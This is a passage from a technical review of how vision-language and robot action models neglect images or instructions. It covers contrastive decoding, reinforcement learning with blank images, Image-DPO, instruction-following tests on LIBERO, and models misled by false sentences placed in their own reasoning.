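| Instruction | 0.39 | 93.6 | 135 | 8 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| Self-introspective | 1.28 | 74.7 | 288 | 81 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3 | 255 | 15 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

The last two columns show why the average score is not enough to judge a method. The self-introspective method has a larger average than the instruction method, but it favours an absent object on about a quarter of the questions. Tripling α triples the size of every correction, including these harmful ones, so the self-introspective method's accuracy falls while the instruction method's rises.

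Chen and colleagues repeated the test with larger models and added 200 photographs for which two to four options were right. For these photographs, an answer counted as correct if it included no absent objects, even if it left out some that were present. The next table gives accuracy in percent at α = 1.

| Model and question type | No contrast | Visual | Instruction | Self-introspective | AvisC |
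|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, one answer | 87.2 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, one answer | 47.2 | 41.2 | 41.7 | 50.1 | 71.3 |
| InstructBLIP-13B, one answer | 21.8 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 31.6 | 39.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, several answers | 88.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 94.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, several answers | 82.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, several answers | 87.0 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 92.5 | 96.0 |
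| InstructBLIP-13B, several answers | 52.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 64.5 | 89.5 |

The self-introspective method and AvisC had positive average scores and raised accuracy in all eight combinations of model and question type. The visual method never raised accuracy, and its average score ranged from −0.08 to 0.18. The instruction method raised accuracy in four combinations and lowered it in four. For InstructBLIP-13B on questions with one answer, the instruction method favoured the true object only 5.6 percent of the time.

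With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the methods ranked in the same order by average score on two other photograph collections, and also when the researchers deleted 10 or 20 percent of the object labels to imitate incomplete labelling. The two successful methods keep opposite kinds of image token, so their success may come from removing most of the picture, regardless of which tokens remain.

The scores did not predict which method would produce the best captions. Without contrastive decoding, 46.4 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses on AMBER, a test of free descriptions, contained a hallucination. The figure was also 46.4 percent with the visual method, 40.2 with the instruction method, 39.0 with the self-introspective method and 48.0 with AvisC. Chen and colleagues attribute part of AvisC's poor result to its effect on later words. When the ordinary model continued from openings generated with AvisC, without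 any further contrast, its hallucination rate rose from 21.3 to 23.3 percent. Openings from the other methods raised it to about 22.5 percent.

### How far the studies disagree

Three studies found weaknesses in visual contrastive decoding. Yin and colleagues found that it mostly shifts answers towards "yes". Bendre and colleagues found that its corrections hardly depend on whether the model is wrong, and Chen and colleagues found that it favours the true object less than half the time in their main test.

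Bendre and colleagues reject the self-introspective method, while Chen and colleagues find it helpful. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In captions, Bendre and colleagues counted changes in the logits of absent objects and found that all three methods raised them more often than they lowered them. But raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the relevant comparison is whether real objects gain more than absent ones. When AvisC corrected an error in CONCOR, it typically raised the true object by 17.4 logits and its strongest rival by 16.2. Counting increases would treat both as failures to suppress, although the true object gained 1.2 logits on its rival.

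By this relative measure, the data from Bendre and colleagues partly support CONCOR. Among the ten highest-scoring words at each step of LLaVA-1.5's captions, the self-introspective method raised the scores of real objects by 0.51 logits on average and lowered those of absent ones by 0.19. Real objects also gained more than absent ones in the two newer models. The method's corrections therefore contain some information about what is in the picture. On POPE, the method's general shift towards "yes" offsets much of the benefit, but this shift does not matter in a choice among five objects, where "yes" is not an option.

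It is less clear whether this information improves answers beyond what greedy decoding achieves, because all the accuracies in CONCOR come from sampling, with no greedy baseline. A degraded pass that only shrank every difference between the options would still give a positive score whenever the true object already ranked above the average absent one. Subtracting it would make sampling pick the top option more often, which would raise measured accuracy without changing any greedy answer. The self-introspective method does more than this, since its accuracy drops at α = 3, but the change in sampling could explain part of the results for AvisC and the instruction method on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

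POPE, CHAIR and CONCOR also use ordinary photographs, so they provide little evidence about how a model handles a picture of a purple banana or a five-legged dog. A developer would need to test a given α on both ordinary and counterfactual pictures, and compare the results with greedy decoding, to find out whether the overrides it corrects outnumber the errors it introduces.

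## How training decides which input a model uses

Training determines how much a model relies on each input, and contrastive decoding changes this afterward. If one input predicts the right output in nearly all training examples, the model gains little by learning to use another.

### How much an input adds

Conditional mutual information measures how much one input adds to what the others already provide. Suppose a robot learns from recorded demonstrations, where v is the camera image, ℓ is the written instruction and a is the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action is

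I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so H(a | v) is the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the image. The instruction can't remove more uncertainty about the action than there was about the instruction itself, so

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Suppose a table holds a mug and a bowl, and each demonstration starts with a request for one of them. If half the requests are for the mug, the instruction adds one bit of information to the image. If 99 in 100 are for the mug, it adds only −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits. If all of them are for the mug, it adds nothing, and a robot that ignores instructions makes no more errors in training than one that follows them. *APT* (2026) proves more generally that if the image leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, an image-only policy's lowest possible loss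 is at most ε above that of a policy with both inputs. *APT* argues that training then tends towards the image-only policy because it is simpler.

The same calculation applies to questions about pictures. If "yellow" is the answer to 99 in 100 training questions about the colour of a banana, the picture can add at most 0.08 bits of information about the answer, on average, to what the question already gives.

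Even when the value is zero, a model may use the input. When the scene and the instruction each identify the task, neither adds information to the other, and the model could learn to rely on either one, depending on how training proceeds.

### Competition between inputs

Networks can neglect an input even when it is as informative as the one they use. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) describes networks trained on two copies of the same input, such as a grey picture of a handwritten digit. Many came to rely on one copy and ignore the other, so the imbalance must have come from the training process.

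*Modality Competition* (2022) analyses this mathematically for networks that learn from several kinds of input at once. Each kind has its own encoder, which starts with random parameters. The network learns only the kinds of input that happen to correlate best with their encoders' starting parameters.

An early lead matters partly because the training signal shrinks as errors disappear. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing between answers, the signal to the right answer's logit is one minus the probability the model gives that answer. If the answer is one of ten equally likely tasks, the signal starts at 0.9. Once one input has raised the probability to 0.99, the signal is 0.01, so the pathway from the other input receives a signal 90 times weaker.

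A network doesn't always learn to use the more useful input first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a small example in which the network first learns to use the input that reduces the loss less. In a model with earlier training, one pathway may also have an advantage from the start because it already works.

### Reinforcement learning without the pictures

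Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on whether the model used the picture to reach it.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems in this way. They varied what accompanied each training question, then tested every model with and without real pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent.

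| Training input besides the question | Tested with real pictures | Tested with grey pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| Real picture | 41.3 | 10.9 |
| Text derived from the picture | 34.6 | 11.4 |
| Nothing | 31.2 | 10.5 |
| Grey picture | 30.0 | 10.4 |

Training without images produced more than half of the improvement. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images produced 78 percent of it. Yet all of these models still needed real images at test time. Testing a trained model without images can therefore show that it uses them, but not that it learned to do so from the training images.

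Blind training can also raise physics scores. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) reports that these gains shrink as more text is deleted from the training questions. It attributes the gains to the remaining wording, the style of the problems, expectations about likely answers and general practice at reasoning.

Ye and colleagues then tested separate visual skills using pairs of pictures, where a model had to answer correctly for both. After training on the geometry problems, the 3-billion-parameter model got better at reading the value an arrow pointed to. Its score rose by 14.3 percentage points when the training used real pictures and by 13.8 when it used grey ones. Its score for finding a named point and reading that point's coordinate barely changed, rising by 1.8 points after training with real pictures and falling by 2.8 after training with grey ones.

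Longer training reduced the ability to find named points, even with real pictures. In two 400-step runs that also trained the visual encoder, accuracy at this task fell from 45.5 to about 41 percent, while accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5 to about 44 percent. A shorter run with real pictures improved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at the same task by 3.5 points, so the loss isn't inevitable.

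### Questions that require looking

Ye and colleagues propose that training questions should be impossible to answer without visual evidence but possible for the model to answer with it. If the model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, the training method has no better answer to reinforce. If the model writes five answers and each has a 50 percent chance of being right, the five will include both right and wrong answers 94 percent of the time. If each has a 95 percent chance, this happens only 23 percent of the time.

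To apply this rule, they generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "what is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" Each plot had a partner that differed in one relevant fact, such as the horizontal position of the lowest point. Without the pictures, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered only 0.3 percent of the questions correctly.

The researchers trained this model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20. Accuracy rose from 42.5 percent to 74.0 percent after 30 steps and to 87.5 percent after 100. Thirty steps of training with grey pictures produced almost none of this improvement in each of four runs. The visual encoder was frozen throughout, so the language model must have learned to use the same visual tokens better.

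Another version kept the real plots but added captions that gave away the answers. The model trained this way improved by only 12.0 points on new plots without captions, compared with 32.3 points when it was trained without captions. A developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the difference, because the model still earned nearly the full reward in training.

The specialised training also lowered the model's score on ordinary visual questions, from 50.9 percent to 41.9 percent after 30 steps on plots alone. Training for 30 steps on ordinary questions instead raised the score to 54.8 percent. A mixture with one third plots kept the ordinary score at 51.9 percent and still gave most of the benefit on crowded plots, although the researchers ran each mixture only once.

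The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to search a picture. But the model has no strong prior about what these plots show, so it might still call a purple banana yellow.

Training can also directly reward a model for using the image. *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) studies models that continue learning from questions without an answer key. A common method rewards an answer if it agrees with the model's other answers, so an answer from memory can get the same reward as one based on the image. The paper adds a reward for visual dependence to distinguish the two.

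### Training on good and damaged pictures

Image-DPO trains a model to give an answer more readily when the picture supports it than when the picture is damaged. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method along with ViLP, one of the collections of counterfactual images described earlier. Image-DPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO). Standard DPO compares a good and a bad answer to the same question, while Image-DPO keeps the question and answer fixed and compares a good picture with a blurred, pixelated or edited version.

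*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) gives the general loss for methods of this kind:

loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(y | m, x) / π_ref(y | m, x)] − β ln [π(y | m′, x) / π_ref(y | m′, x)] )

Here x is the question, y is the answer, m is the good picture and m′ is the damaged one. The model being trained gives the probabilities π, and a fixed copy of it gives π_ref. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference.

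For each model, let D = ln π(y | m, x) − ln π(y | m′, x), which is how much more the good picture supports the answer than the damaged one does. The expression inside σ then equals β(D − D_ref), so the loss falls as the picture's content gains influence over the answer. But the model can lower the loss by becoming less likely to give the answer for the damaged picture, without becoming more likely to give it for the good one.

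*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* raises another objection, that an offset in the DPO comparison limits what the model can learn when the two pictures differ. Ordinary DPO compares two answers to one input, so a term that depends only on the input cancels. With two different pictures it doesn't cancel, which leaves an offset that varies between training examples.

The gains were modest. With a misleading fact before each question, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ViLP's counterfactual pictures rose from 29.7 to 34.2 percent, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's rose from 35.3 to 38.2 percent. Cambrian-8B improved from 8.7 to 20.8 percent, but some of that gain may come from better formatting, because about 62 percent of its original answers broke the instruction to reply in one word. All three models still scored far below people, who reached 98 percent.

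Comparing pictures seemed to matter. Ordinary DPO on similar data raised LLaVA-1.5-7B only to 31.3 percent, or 31.0 percent with damaged pictures added. Image-DPO also raised accuracy from 71.3 to 75.0 percent on pictures where the usual answer was correct. Its main drawback is that it needs newly generated pictures. Without them, accuracy on the counterfactual pictures reached only 31.2 percent.

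### When the scene overrules the instruction

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies often rely on the images and neglect the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) describes this with Bayes' rule. The scene gives the policy a prior over actions, and the instruction is evidence about which action the user wants.

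In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without any instructions to test how much the instruction adds. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table compares this policy's success rate, in percent, with that of a normally trained policy.

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
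| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task, so a policy can succeed without reading the instruction. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction specifies which one to do.

Xie and Alanwar used this difference to test whether models neglect an input because they don't weigh cues by reliability at all, or because they drop a cue that was redundant in training instead of giving it a small weight. Their experiment with a marker on a ruler had already counted against the first explanation, because all six vision-language models shifted weight towards the more reliable cue.

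The researchers ran 21,350 trials with OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open policy OpenVLA, and 5,400 with π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In the main test, the robot started in the scene for one task but received the instruction for another task that was possible there. The researchers recorded which task it completed first. They repeated the test with paraphrased, damaged and missing instructions. The table shows the percentage of trials in the Goal suite in which each policy completed the instructed task.

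| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97 | 97 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 96 |
| Content words only | 74 | 82 |
| 30 percent of words deleted | 67 | 77 |
| Random letters or nothing | 10–13 | 7–12 |

When the instructions were unreadable, both policies performed a default task, so the successes in the last row are mostly cases where the default happened to be the instructed task.

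In the Object suite, where the layout identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT followed a swapped instruction 0 to 1 percent of the time and completed the scene's usual task 97 to 100 percent of the time. Replacing the matching instruction with random letters did not hurt performance. These results support the idea that models learn to ignore a redundant cue during training. A single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all the suites showed the same contrast, following swapped instructions 98 percent of the time in the Goal suite and never in the Object suite. It had evidently learned to use instructions only in the scenes that required them.

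The results for π0.5 weaken the case for this idea as a general rule. When instructions conflicted with the scene's usual task in the Object suite, π0.5 completed the instructed task 28 percent of the time, the usual task 30 percent of the time and neither task 42 percent of the time. It also depended on readable instructions more than OpenVLA-OFT did, and its success in this suite fell to between 62 and 72 percent without them. π0.5 had therefore learned to use instructions even though the training scenes made them redundant, but it often failed to follow them when they conflicted with the scene.

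### The coloured tag

The comparison between suites shows only a correlation, because the suites differ in more than how much the instruction adds. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried to make the instruction redundant in the Goal suite. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal demonstrations with a coloured square in the corner of every main-camera frame, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. They also trained a control policy on the same demonstrations without the square.

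When the coloured square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the tagged policy followed the instruction 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the control. If a policy drops the instruction whenever the image predicts the task, it should have followed the square. When the instructions were unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square only 7 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent for the control. It had hardly learned the tag after 15,005 training steps.

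This result is evidence against the claim that an informative image is enough to make a policy stop using its instructions. It is consistent with the information measure, because the tag also added no information once the policy could use the instruction. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the policy relied on the instruction because OpenVLA's earlier training had already taught it to use instructions. But the square covered less than 2 percent of the image, and fine-tuning changed only a limited set of parameters, so the tag may have been hard to learn for other reasons. Training the policy on tagged frames with blank instructions would show whether it could learn the tag when nothing else identified the task.

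### Information collapse and a proposed remedy

People usually collect robot data by repeating one task in one scene, so the uncertainty about the instruction given the visual input, H(ℓ | v), is close to zero and the instruction can add almost no information. Lian and colleagues call this "information collapse" and argue that it prevents a policy from learning to depend on instructions. The π0.5 results suggest the weaker conclusion that the data don't require the policy to use instructions, though it may still do so because of its earlier training or its design.

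Their remedy, LangForce, adds a training objective based on the ratio

ln [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = ln p(ℓ | a, v) − ln p(ℓ | v)

The right side measures how much the action helps an observer guess the instruction, beyond what the scene already reveals. Suppose 99 in 100 requests are for the mug, the other is for the bowl, and the robot always picks up the right object. Reaching for the bowl scores ln(1/0.01) = 4.6, while reaching for the mug scores only ln(1/0.99) = 0.01. The objective therefore gives most weight to the rare cases in which the scene alone would mislead the robot. But if every request is for the mug, the score is always zero, so Lian and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations of several tasks in each scene as the long-term solution.

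The implementation is also less direct than the formula. It estimates the effect of the action from internal states that the network computes from the image alone. These states can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't in the image, so the method may help in some other way, such as preserving the language skills that robot training tends to damage.

LangForce raised success from 55.2 to 66.5 percent on SimplerEnv, a simulated test that differs visually from the training data. Its change to the network's design alone, without the new objective, reached 57.5 percent. Lian and colleagues also trained a real Franka arm to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene, where the correct choice depended on the instruction. The arm succeeded in 97 of 120 trials with LangForce and 71 of 120 without it. With a block of an unfamiliar colour, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials using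 LangForce and 2 of 30 without it.

Another approach trains the instruction pathway first. *LA4VLA* (2026) starts with pairs of instructions and movements, without images. The paper tests whether a policy follows language by keeping an instruction such as "move left" fixed while removing the image or replacing it with one that suggests a different movement.

### Unfamiliar instructions in familiar scenes

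Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a test that gives the robot new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. On average, π0.5 completed the new task 13 percent of the time and the scene's original task 61 percent of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4 and 79 percent. In one group of tasks, removing the object that the robot had learned to pick up raised the average success of three policies on the new tasks from 20 to 40 percent. Some of the failures with the object present therefore happened because the policies defaulted to the familiar task, not because they lacked the skill for the new one.

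The correction, Counterfactual Action Guidance, applies the contrastive formula to movements. It compares the actions the policy proposes with and without the instruction, then enlarges the difference between them, by half for π0.5. This raised π0.5's success rate on the new tasks from 13.2 to 16.8 percent. The rate rose to 21.7 percent when the no-instruction action came from a separate policy trained without instructions.

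The researchers also tried fine-tuning π0.5 with some of the instructions deleted at random, so that one model could produce actions both with and without an instruction. This made the problem worse. On one group of tasks, the share of trials in which the robot touched the requested object fell from 39.3 to 9.5 percent, probably because the policy had been trained to act without instructions.

They then tested the version with the separate policy on a real Franka arm. For most scenes, the training data included 20 demonstrations of one task and one each of two others. The correction raised the success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points and the rate of touching the right object by 9.4 points. The delay for each batch of movements rose from 80 to 133 milliseconds, and memory use nearly doubled.

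A few more demonstrations helped as well. The table adds up successes on four of the rarely demonstrated tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each rare task | π0.5 | π0.5 with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations per task helped more than the correction alone. This fits the information account, because even a few examples of another task in the same scene make the instruction useful.

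### Reaching for where an object used to be

A policy can respond to the instruction and still ignore what the camera shows. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested six policies by moving the requested object or asking for a different one, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went where the scene's original task required, whatever the instruction. The three π-family policies usually went to where the requested object had been during training, even after it had moved. This may explain some of the trials in which Xie and Alanwar found that π0.5 completed neither task.

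This error resembles calling a purple banana yellow, because a remembered location overrides the visible one. In π0.5, the part of the network that processes the object's name did attend to the object's new position. Zhang and colleagues then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction can affect movement. With neither blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the main and wrist camera images reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action raised it to 64. The policy was therefore using the object's visible position, but the direct route often steered the arm to the old one.

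When objects were in their usual places, π0.5 reached them in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. During training, using an object's memorized location and finding it in the image led to the same movement, so nothing in training favored using the image, which would still work after the object moved.

One weakness of the correction by Fang and colleagues is that it enlarges the whole effect of the instruction, which strengthens the remembered location as well as the visual search. Zhang and colleagues found that the version of the correction without a separate policy lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7 to 87.7 percent. When they moved a can of soup, that version reduced successful reaches from 21 to 5 in 50 trials.

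Their alternative adjusts the two routes separately. If v now stands for the movement that the policy predicts, v_g for the contribution of the route through the main camera image and v_d for that of the direct route, the new movement is

v_new = v + 5v_g − v_d

On one suite with moved objects, this raised success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, while success on the original tasks fell only to 95.2 percent. The method needs no further training but does need extra computation at every step, and the researchers tested it only in simulation. The policy must also be able to find the object by name. When the target was a bottle of barbecue sauce, π0.5 attended to it little more than to other objects, and neither strengthening the visual route nor suppressing the direct one improved its reaching.

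## When a model trusts its own earlier text over the image

A robot policy that reaches for an object's old location is following something it learned in training. A model that reasons in words can also be misled by its own earlier text, because every sentence it writes becomes part of its input. If it misreads the image early on, later steps can rely on the written mistake even though the image is still available.

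### Why a note adds little evidence

Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B and has written a note about the image. Bayes' rule splits the evidence into two terms:

total evidence = ln [ P(image | A) / P(image | B) ] + ln [ P(note | image, A) / P(note | image, B) ]

The model wrote the note from the image, so given the image, the note does not depend on the true answer. The two probabilities in the second term are therefore equal, and the term is ln 1 = 0. An ideal observer that can still see the image learns nothing more about the answer from the note.

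Suppose a clear picture should provide log-odds of +5 for the right answer, but the model misreads it as −2 and repeats the mistake in three notes. With no prior either way, the log-odds should stay at −2, or about 7 to 1 for the wrong answer. If the model treats each note as independent evidence, it gets −2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −8, or about 3,000 to 1. Looking again may not correct this, because a correct second reading replaces only the first −2 with +5. The three notes still contribute −6, so the total is −1 and the model keeps its wrong answer.

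A model's earlier note about an image deserves some weight if its readings vary from one look to the next, because the earlier reading is then a partly independent measurement. That justifies counting the reading once, however often the model repeats it. Notes can also save work by recording a sum or an intermediate step, but this doesn't add new evidence about the image.

### Planting a false sentence

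Lyu and colleagues planted false sentences in models' reasoning about 3,000 questions, split equally between everyday photographs, charts and mathematics problems printed as images. Each false sentence changed one fact, such as a colour or the value of a bar, and so implied a particular wrong answer.

The ten open models had 7 to 35 billion parameters. Their scores cover only questions they answered correctly both unaided and after a true sentence. A second version replaced the image with a written scene description, the chart's data table or the text of the problem. The table gives averages in percent.

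| Material | Right after a harmless sentence | Right after a false sentence | Gave the planted answer | Right after a false sentence, with text replacing the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94 | 50 | 46 | 86 |
| Charts | 96 | 69 | 20 | 79 |
| Printed mathematics | 94 | 78 | 14 | 87 |

The last column covers only questions that a model could solve from either source, but the scores with images were almost the same on that smaller set. Recovery from photographs ranged from 84 percent for Gemma-4-26B to 16 percent for ERNIE-4.5-VL. Nine of the ten models recovered more often from the description than from the photograph. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, which recovered 52 percent of the time from the description and 59 percent from the photograph.

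The descriptions' writers had not seen the questions, so the researchers added a clause wherever a description left out the relevant fact. In a sample of 500, the gap between text and image averaged 31 points for descriptions without an added clause and 49 for those with one, so the additions explain only part of the gap. A description that names the colour may still be stronger evidence for these models than the photograph, as Barua and colleagues found for other passages, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models underweight images.

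Uncertainty about the picture explains little of the failure. On photographs where a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 99 percent, average recovery was only 47.5 percent. A model that treated the planted sentence as a second, equally reliable reading would end up at even odds, close to this average. But individual models ranged from 11 to 83 percent, so no single rule describes all of them.

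Recovery usually fell further when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image". For Qwen3-VL-30B on photographs, it dropped from 64 to 41 percent, although the added words give no new information about the picture. Recovery improved slowly with model size. Within the Qwen3.5 family, it was 14 percent on photographs at 2 billion parameters, 37 percent at both 4 and 9 billion, and 50 percent at 35 billion.

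### Mistakes the models made themselves

A model might treat a planted sentence as information it had been given, so the test may overstate how much models defer to their own mistakes. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) also collected errors that four versions of Qwen3-VL had made unprompted. The models corrected 21 to 42 percent of these errors when they reconsidered with their faulty reasoning still in view, compared with 46 to 61 percent in a matched condition without that reasoning.

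Fan and colleagues tested which parts of a model's earlier reasoning lead it to answer incorrectly about a new picture. They used pairs of similar pictures with different answers. Each of 16 models reasoned about one picture, then received the other with its earlier reasoning still in place. Deleting the sentences that contained observations, or deductions from them, raised the share of answers that matched the new picture by 44 percentage points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the stated final answer hardly changed which answer the models preferred.

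This fits double counting, since the influence comes from the reported observations rather than from the length of the text or the earlier answer. But reversing the order of the sentences reporting those observations slightly weakened their influence, raising the share of updated answers by 6 percentage points. Order would not affect a model that only added up independent pieces of evidence, so the sentences probably also work as a ready-made argument that the model can follow.

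Even after a model corrects its answer, the correction may be fragile. After a model had switched to the right answer, the researchers deleted the new observations from its reasoning but left the image in place. The model then gave the old answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent in runs that had never contained the old notes.

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), Shi, Yang and colleagues used pairs of pictures to test whether sentences such as "let me check the image again" lead to an actual check. After a model had reasoned about one picture, they swapped in the other, added a sentence of this kind and let the model continue. The version of Qwen3-VL-235B trained for long reasoning scored 89 percent when it saw the new picture from the start and 34 percent after a swap. The ordinary version fell less, from 81 to 61 percent. Keeping more of the old reasoning lowered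 accuracy further.

The low scores overstate the risk in ordinary use, because pictures do not normally change halfway through an answer. They do show that when a model writes that it will check the picture, this is poor evidence that it does. When the request to look again came from the user, the reasoning version scored 85 percent with all its old reasoning still present, so it was able to use the new picture.

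### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Many researchers attribute these failures to fading attention to the image. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then falls, while attention to the model's own text rises. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) finds a similar trend in what models write. As the reasoning goes on, they reconsider the image less often, while they reconsider their logic most often around the middle.

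Attention to the image declines partly because a model's attention across all tokens adds up to one, so each new sentence takes a share. If a model attended equally to 1,000 image tokens and 100 prompt tokens, the image would receive 91 percent of the attention. After the model had written 1,000 more tokens, the image would receive 48 percent, even though the model still attended equally to every token. The image may also be less necessary once the model's text correctly records what the image shows.

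Attending to the image also doesn't guarantee that a model will check its earlier text against it. Lyu and colleagues compared cases where models recovered from the planted sentence with cases where they followed it, across four models and three kinds of material. In nine of the twelve comparisons, attention to the image did not clearly differ. MiMo-VL-7B attended to the object in question just as strongly when it gave the wrong answer.

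The two attempts to raise attention to the image directly gave different results. Shi and colleagues doubled the weight on image tokens after a swap, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 37 to 55 percent. In the planted-sentence test, doubling attention scores for the image lowered recovery by 2.7 points in InternVL3.5-8B and raised it by 0.5 points in MiMo-VL-7B. The studies used different models, and the second changed only the middle layers, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the kind of error or the method.

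Evidence on hallucination is also mixed. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from and found that the reasoning models did worse on five perception tests. Among six 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on a later test, the two that wrote the least about perception questions (around 90 to 110 tokens) scored 62 and 63 percent, while the two that wrote the most (around 160 to 190 tokens) scored 56 and 59 percent. But those two had been trained differently from the other four, so length may not be the cause.

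When Liu and colleagues varied the length of reasoning within a model, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. Mathematics tasks benefited from longer reasoning than perception tasks did, and empty reasoning hurt both. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) finds that hallucination-free reasoning almost always leads to a hallucination-free answer, so the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) instead identifies divergent thinking as a key cause of hallucinations.

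Reasoning helps when a question needs several steps. On the visual mathematics and academic questions that Shi and colleagues used, without any swap, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76 percent and the ordinary version 69 percent. For Kimi-VL, the figures were 70 and 48 percent. On ViSiP-Bench, however, Ma and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3-VL-8B keep more of its blind answers and lowered its accuracy from 51 to 43 percent. A developer who shortened all reasoning to avoid such errors would also lose the gains on multi-step questions.

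### Looking again

The most direct way to correct a wrong first reading is to get a better one. Cropping and enlarging part of a picture often corrects the answer, but it also gives the model more tokens and computation. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* by also cropping and enlarging a random region of equal size. They studied questions that three open models got wrong on the whole picture but right after receiving a crop of the relevant region.

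When the first picture had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, enlarging the relevant region corrected 47 to 73 percent of these errors, even though the enlargement used only pixels the model had already received. Enlarging a random region corrected 1 to 3 percent, and repeating the relevant region's existing visual tokens corrected 4 to 19 percent. A second look at small details therefore helps mainly because the encoder produces a finer reading.

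Ge and colleagues took the correct region from human labels, but a model in use has to find it itself. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B chose its own crops. In the control condition, it got the same written hint and extra turn but no crop. It answered 31 of 43 questions about small details correctly with the crop and 30 without. On questions about space around objects, it got 10 of 21 right with the crop and 14 without. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) argues that a model can often be trained to get the benefit of zooming in a single pass, since a crop contains nothing that isn't in the full picture.

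In *VisRef*, Ghosal, Kim and colleagues (2026) put image tokens back into the input during reasoning. After each step, their method selects 30 percent of the tokens, favouring ones that relate to the current reasoning and differ from each other. They compared it with prompting the model to keep thinking in text, with the same stopping rule for both. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, InternVL3.5-8B scored 68 percent normally, 74 percent with extra text and 79 percent with the image tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 74, 74 and 77 percent in the same three conditions.

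Methods that share a stopping rule can still use different amounts of computation. In InternVL3.5-8B, each step adds roughly 530 image tokens to about 615 text tokens. Ghosal and colleagues therefore also compared their method with several parallel lines of text-only reasoning under a fixed budget of thinking tokens. With 14,000 tokens, their method was about 6 points ahead on MM-Star, another test of visual reasoning. The comparison lacks a control that reinserts tokens from an unrelated image, which would show how much of the gain depends on the content of the image tokens.

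Another remedy is to block attention from the new answer to the earlier reasoning. Fan and colleagues tested this on five Qwen models after the picture changed. Blocking removed the old mistake more reliably than it restored the right answer. The share of responses that repeated the old answer fell from 39 to 4 percent, while the share that matched the new picture rose from 35 to 54 percent. The share that matched neither picture rose from about 25 to 43 percent, although every model had solved both pictures when given them separately.

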